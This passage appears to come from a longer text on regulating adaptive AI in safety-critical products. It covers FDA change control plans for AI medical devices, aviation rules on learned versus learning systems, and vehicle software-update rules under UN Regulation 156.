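The protocol has four parts: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also link each planned change to the parts that apply to it, so that a general promise of testing cannot cover a change for which nobody has designed a suitable test. A plan can include automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals.

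The FDA's 2019 discussion paper shows which changes a plan covers, using a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive care patients for instability. If retraining reduces false alarms in the way the manufacturer described, the new version can go into use. If the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it needs a new review before advertising this, because the original plan did not include that claim.

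One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law on change control plans existed. In a 2021 action plan, the agency noted that the manufacturer, Caption Health, had used a predetermined change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). According to the commercial site IntuitionLabs, 10.2% of new clearances for AI devices included an authorised plan by 2025.

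That percentage should not be applied to every AI device on the market. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026, but some of those devices were authorised long before the plans became available. The low figures also do not show that the plans fail, because a manufacturer that does not intend to retrain its frozen model has little reason to write a plan.

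The FDA's approach moves the main question from whether a version is safe to whether a procedure would stop an unsafe version. That is harder to answer, because a weak procedure can go wrong repeatedly. Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of making the device more dangerous and still passing every test in the plan. If the manufacturer releases 60 updates, the probability that at least one of them does so is

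1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

A regulator who reviewed each update separately might also miss some of these. But under a plan, no outsider examines an update before it reaches patients, so the FDA has to be confident in the tests from the start.

The approach also suits some functions better than others. A doctor can disregard a heart image that looks wrong, but nobody has time to check the truck's detector before the braking decision. For the truck, such a plan would be most convincing if a fixed supervisor stayed in place throughout. The FDA may extend the idea beyond AI, as its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

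### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), distinguishes learned systems, which acquire their behaviour during development and stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which continue to change while in use. The FAA proposes to treat them differently and to proceed in small steps, beginning with lower-risk uses.

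A learned system fits existing practice because it has a finished version that people can test and identify, which a learning system lacks. Manufacturers can train a better version later, but the change needs approval like any other change to an aircraft's design, although authorised companies can approve many minor changes themselves.

*Getting to trust AI*, an article by Flaherty in a trade magazine for uncrewed vehicles, describes a W-shaped development process for learned systems. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with specification down one side and the matching tests up the other. The W adds a second V for learning. Engineers check that the data are suitable and sufficient, verify the training process, and measure how the model performs on data it has not seen. They then put the model on the aircraft's hardware and verify that it still has the same properties.

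Flaherty concludes that the process is likely to restrict self-learning designs, because a function that is not fixed cannot be certified. That reason holds if a certificate must specify one exact behaviour. A certificate could instead specify a range, as with the truck's braking distance, and engineers could verify every setting within it. Such a range would be hard to define for NASA's adaptive F-15 controls, which had to cope with unforeseen damage.

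A learned system may depend on parts that change without its developers' knowledge. Flaherty reports that makers of graphics processors often fix faults in their drivers without announcing it, and that a new chip design appears about every 18 months. One processor comes with 650 kilobytes of internal control code that its maker treats as a trade secret. Aviation developers are therefore advised to use programmable chips whose code they can inspect and document. Otherwise, an aircraft manufacturer could freeze its model and still no longer know exactly what it had certified.

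The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which excludes models that learn in operation. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but only if developers train the models beforehand and freeze them by the time of approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

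The industry standard is following the same order, and its first edition concentrates on models that are trained before use. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, have been preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, and it was still a draft in 2025. Once published, it could give manufacturers an agreed way to show that a learned system is acceptable, but it would not cover systems that learn in flight.

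The AI Act does not apply its technical requirements directly to aircraft either. The Omnibus amended EU aviation law so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the same approach applies to motor vehicles, so the effect in both fields will depend on future technical rules.

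### Software updates for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's December 2024 specification for AI safety, also covers the period after sale. Manufacturers are expected to monitor how the AI performs on the road, re-evaluate it periodically, and approve any changed version themselves before releasing it. The specification is voluntary and gives no authority the power to accept or reject an update.

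The legal rules come from type approval, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU, Japan and many other countries follow UN regulations for this purpose. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates. The authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing them and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer then goes through these steps:

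1. It records which software versions are in the vehicle and which vehicles will receive the update.
2. It assesses whether the update affects any approved system, or adds, alters or disables functions that the approval covers.
3. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. If not, it can release the update and keep the records for inspection.
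4. For a wireless update, it makes sure that the vehicle can return to the previous version, or to a safe state, if the installation fails.

In the second step, the manufacturer makes the first decision. Suppose a company retrains the pedestrian detector in its emergency braking system and repeats the approval tests, in which the car has to brake for a dummy crossing the road. If the new version passes them all, the company might reasonably conclude that the approval still holds. But a small set of standard tests could easily fail to reveal a change like the one in the retrained truck detector, which made 40% fewer errors but missed 80% more people.

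Regulation 156 also defines a software update as a package that brings the software to a new version, including changes to its configuration. A car that adjusted its own detector while driving would produce no package for the manufacturer to assess or record. The regulation does not expressly forbid such learning, but its procedure gives the manufacturer no point at which to decide whether the approval still covers the car.

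The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can generally release new software without asking the federal regulator first. The regulator acts mainly after problems appear, through investigations and recalls. States can add their own conditions for driverless cars, and California used this power to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026.
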